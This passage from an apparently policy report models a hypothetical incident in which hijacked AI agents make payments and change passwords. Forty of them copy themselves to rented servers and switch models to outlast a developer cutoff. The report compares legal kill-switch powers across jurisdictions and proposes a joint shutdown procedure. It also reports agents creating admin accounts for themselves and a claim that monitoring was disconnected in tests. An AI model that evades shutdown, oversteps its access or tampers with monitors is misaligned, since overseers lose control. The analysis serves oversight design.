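A Singapore minister could order almost anyone to act if an essential service were threatened, but these payments do not threaten one. It is 8:30 p.m. in Washington. The analyst would struggle to work out whom to call there, because the June executive order gives AI security tasks to five officials and, as Perez notes, does not name a lead.

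Her calls eventually wake the wholesaler's on-call engineer. He finds that the agents have changed the administrator password on the Irish servers, so he calls the developer. At minute 90 the developer starts refusing all requests from the wholesaler's account, and the count stops at 36,000.

At hour 2 no agent is taking new actions, though all 400 programs are still running in Ireland and retrying their requests. The host can freeze the programs at its customer's request. The wholesaler and the developer know roughly what happened, but nobody has told the code-hosting site. No authority has ordered anything or needed to, because the developer agreed to act.

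If the developer had refused, the Commerce Department could have sent it an export control letter about its German customer, but the legal grounds would have been weak. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Commerce's opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 treated remote access to cloud software as outside the export rules.

European authorities would also have had trouble stopping the agents. Paying invoices and maintaining ordering software are not high-risk uses under the AI Act, so the German market authority would have had little to enforce against the wholesaler. The Irish cybersecurity supervisor could have instructed the host, but the host could have replied that it had met its own security duties. The European Commission could have asked the developer to restrict its model, but it would have had no quick way to enforce the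 request.

After one day the wholesaler wants its agents turned back on, because nobody is paying its suppliers. A customer that received the harmful code could sue the unknown criminal and ask a US judge to keep the agents off. The order could bind the developer and the code-hosting site, but probably not the Irish host or the Singapore payment service unless they had staff or assets in the United States.

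The companies also have to check and reverse the agents' actions. If each action takes two minutes, 36,000 would take 1,200 hours, or 30 working weeks for one person. If the agents had been stopped after 10 minutes, the cleanup would take about 133 hours.

A temporary restraining order signed on day 1 expires on day 15 unless the judge extends it. A Commerce letter has no fixed end date. If a European market authority had given a company the full 15 working days to correct its system, the deadline would still be almost a week away on day 15.

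The AI Act's postponed high-risk rules and the AI Kill Switch Act also set a reporting limit of fifteen days, so an official who relied on either report might not hear of an incident like this one until its third week.

### Forty agents change models

Now suppose that 40 of the agents copy their programs to rented servers elsewhere at minute 20 and switch to an open-weight model. They keep the wholesaler's passwords for the code-hosting site and the payment service. The developer still cuts off the wholesaler's account at minute 90, this time because an official has ordered it to.

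| Time since the start | Actions if nobody stops the agents | Actions if the developer stops all 400 at minute 90 | Actions if 40 agents left at minute 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 30 minutes | 12,000 | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| 2 hours | 48,000 | 36,000 | 37,200 |
| 1 day | 576,000 | 36,000 | 90,000 |
| 15 days | 8,640,000 | 36,000 | 896,400 |

The order stops 360 of the 400 agents and cuts the rate from 400 actions a minute to 40. Over the next 15 hours, the remaining 40 agents take as many actions as all 400 took before the order. By day 15, about 96% of all the actions have happened after the order.

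The developer may not notice that anything is wrong. Its records show that 360 agents stopped when it refused their requests and that 40 had stopped sending requests 70 minutes earlier. It could truthfully tell the official that it had complied.

An order at minute 19 would have stopped all the agents after 7,600 actions, assuming they needed the developer's model to arrange their move. By minute 21, the developer could no longer stop 40 of them.

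The code-hosting site and the payment service could still stop the harm from all 400 agents, wherever they run, by suspending the wholesaler's accounts. The wholesaler could also ask both companies to cancel its passwords. Either step would fail if the agents had opened other accounts, as OpenAI's agents did in July when they created administrator accounts for themselves. Cutting off the wholesaler's accounts is probably still the best option in this version of the incident, but it depends on two companies that are not operators of the AI system under the AI Act.

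### The candidate authorities compared

The table lists the main powers a responder might use. It includes Australia and Korea for comparison, though neither has a company in the incident. It omits the US president's wartime communications power and the Defense Production Act because they fit the incident poorly.

| Who decides | Whom they can bind | Trigger | Fastest documented or statutory time | Who reviews it |
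|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company | Itself, and customers through its contracts | A security risk or a breach of its terms | 5½ hours from alert to stopping AI agents (OpenAI, 2026); under two minutes for a livestream (Twitch, 2022) | A court, if a customer sues |
| A CERT | Nobody, in most countries | A report of an incident | It can give advice at once | Not applicable |
| EU cybersecurity supervisor | Companies under NIS2, such as larger cloud hosts | A need to prevent or remedy an incident, within the directive's duties | No waiting period if delay would impede action | National courts |
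| CISA | US federal civilian agencies | A known or reasonably suspected threat to their systems | Agencies had until the end of the next day (February 2026) | Congress, through a yearly report |
| Australian home affairs minister | Companies with critical infrastructure | A serious national risk that the company can't or won't deal with | At once by oral authorisation, put in writing within 48 hours | Courts, on legality only |
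| Singapore minister | Any person or organisation | A serious and imminent threat to essential services or national interests | No waiting period | High Court, by judicial review |
| EU market surveillance authority | The AI system's provider, deployer, importer or distributor | A risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, usually with a breach of the AI Act | No prior hearing if the case is too urgent | National courts; the Commission if another country objects |
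| European Commission, AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models | A restriction must be "necessary and appropriate" | No fixed minimum, but no interim measures | Court of Justice of the EU |
| European Commission, Digital Services Act | The largest platforms and search engines | A serious threat to public security or health | No fixed time; national regulators must recommend it first | Court of Justice of the EU |
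| Head of a Korean central agency | Developers, providers and users | Imminent harm to life or body | No waiting period | The recipient may refuse for good cause |
| US Commerce Department | The company named in the letter | An export of controlled technology | Under five hours from letter to cutoff (June 2026) | Courts, on narrow grounds |
| US president and Treasury | Anyone under US law dealing with a named foreign person | A foreign threat covered by a declared emergency | The same day, if the emergency is already in force | Federal courts |
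| US federal judge | The defendant, and others who have notice and act with it | A likely win and likely irreparable harm | Under nine hours from lawsuit to order (March 2025) | The same judge, then an appeals court |
| US homeland security secretary (bill, not law) | The largest AI companies | A "covered incident" that has occurred | "As soon as practicable" | The secretary on request, or an appeals court |

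The last row shows what H.R. 9917 would add. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported on 26 November that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. The deadline in that row comes from Anadolu Agency.

In practice, none of these authorities could bind all five companies. Binding all five would take at least four decisions: one by the German market authority for the wholesaler, one by the Irish supervisor for the host, one by a US judge for the developer and the code-hosting site, and one by a Singapore minister for the payment service.

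On these facts, only the judge would clearly have grounds to act. Even at the fastest speed in the table, the order would take about nine hours, and by then 400 agents would have taken 216,000 actions. Commerce took almost five hours to get Fable offline, and in that time the same agents would have taken nearly 120,000 actions.

The companies' contracts would not fill the gap either. Perez points out that the AI Act will require the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on technical access, but the provision does not specify their obligations to each other when the system has to stop.

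### The same incident under a common procedure

The EU, the United States and Singapore have no agreed procedure for stopping agents in an incident like this one. Under a hypothetical agreement, each would have one duty officer, and companies would have preset triggers. An order from any of the three officers would take effect in all three jurisdictions for an hour, and an officer in another jurisdiction would have to approve any extension.

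The payment service responds when it sees fifty new recipients in a minute. By minute 2, the service has put all of the wholesaler's unsettled payments on hold and alerted the Singapore officer. She looks up the wholesaler in a shared register, which lists its developer, its host and the accounts its agents use. She signs an order at minute 8. At minute 10, the developer refuses the agents' requests, the host freezes their programs, and the code-hosting site and the payment service suspend their accounts.

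The agents have attempted 4,000 actions. The hold has caught 1,600 payments, so 2,400 actions have taken effect. None of the agents has had time to change models.

With the procedure, nobody had to wait for the wholesaler's engineer to wake up, find the right official in another country, or get four authorities to make separate decisions. These times are optimistic, though, because they assume everyone answers immediately and the register is correct.

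The trigger could also miss the agents. If the criminal had limited them to 40 new recipients a minute, the analyst would still have read the first alert at minute 30. Carrying out the order would again have taken eight minutes, so the agents would have stopped at minute 38, after 15,200 actions. Of the 80 minutes the procedure saves, 52 therefore come from the officers and the mutual recognition of orders, and 28 come from the trigger. By minute 38, 40 agents would have left the developer, so the order would have to include the code-hosting site and the payment service.

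Better monitoring by the wholesaler might improve detection. Perez cites a study in which a simple monitor caught about 95% of violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. But that was a research result, and an agent may be able to interfere with a monitor on its own company's systems. In *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, Satter, Seetharaman and Cai cited one unnamed person who said monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier OpenAI tests. OpenAI said the story contained inaccuracies but did not specify them. The payment service's trigger has an advantage here because it runs on another company's systems.

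Tracing harm to the agents responsible can take much longer than detecting it. During the attack on Hugging Face, an American duty officer with the authority to order a stop would not have known which company to call.

Even with clear authority, the officer may not act. Pilots are supposed to abandon a landing if their approach is unstable, but according to figures Perez cites, they do so in only about 3% of cases. An officer woken at 3 a.m. by a foreign colleague's order might also hesitate to extend it.

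Mutual recognition also makes mistakes spread faster. If the Singapore officer named the wrong account, an honest company could lose its agents in three jurisdictions within ten minutes. The one-hour limit would reduce the damage, but the company would still need someone to contact that night.

Even if everything goes well, the companies still have to check the 2,400 actions that took effect. At two minutes each, that would take one person two working weeks. Some of the money may already be gone.
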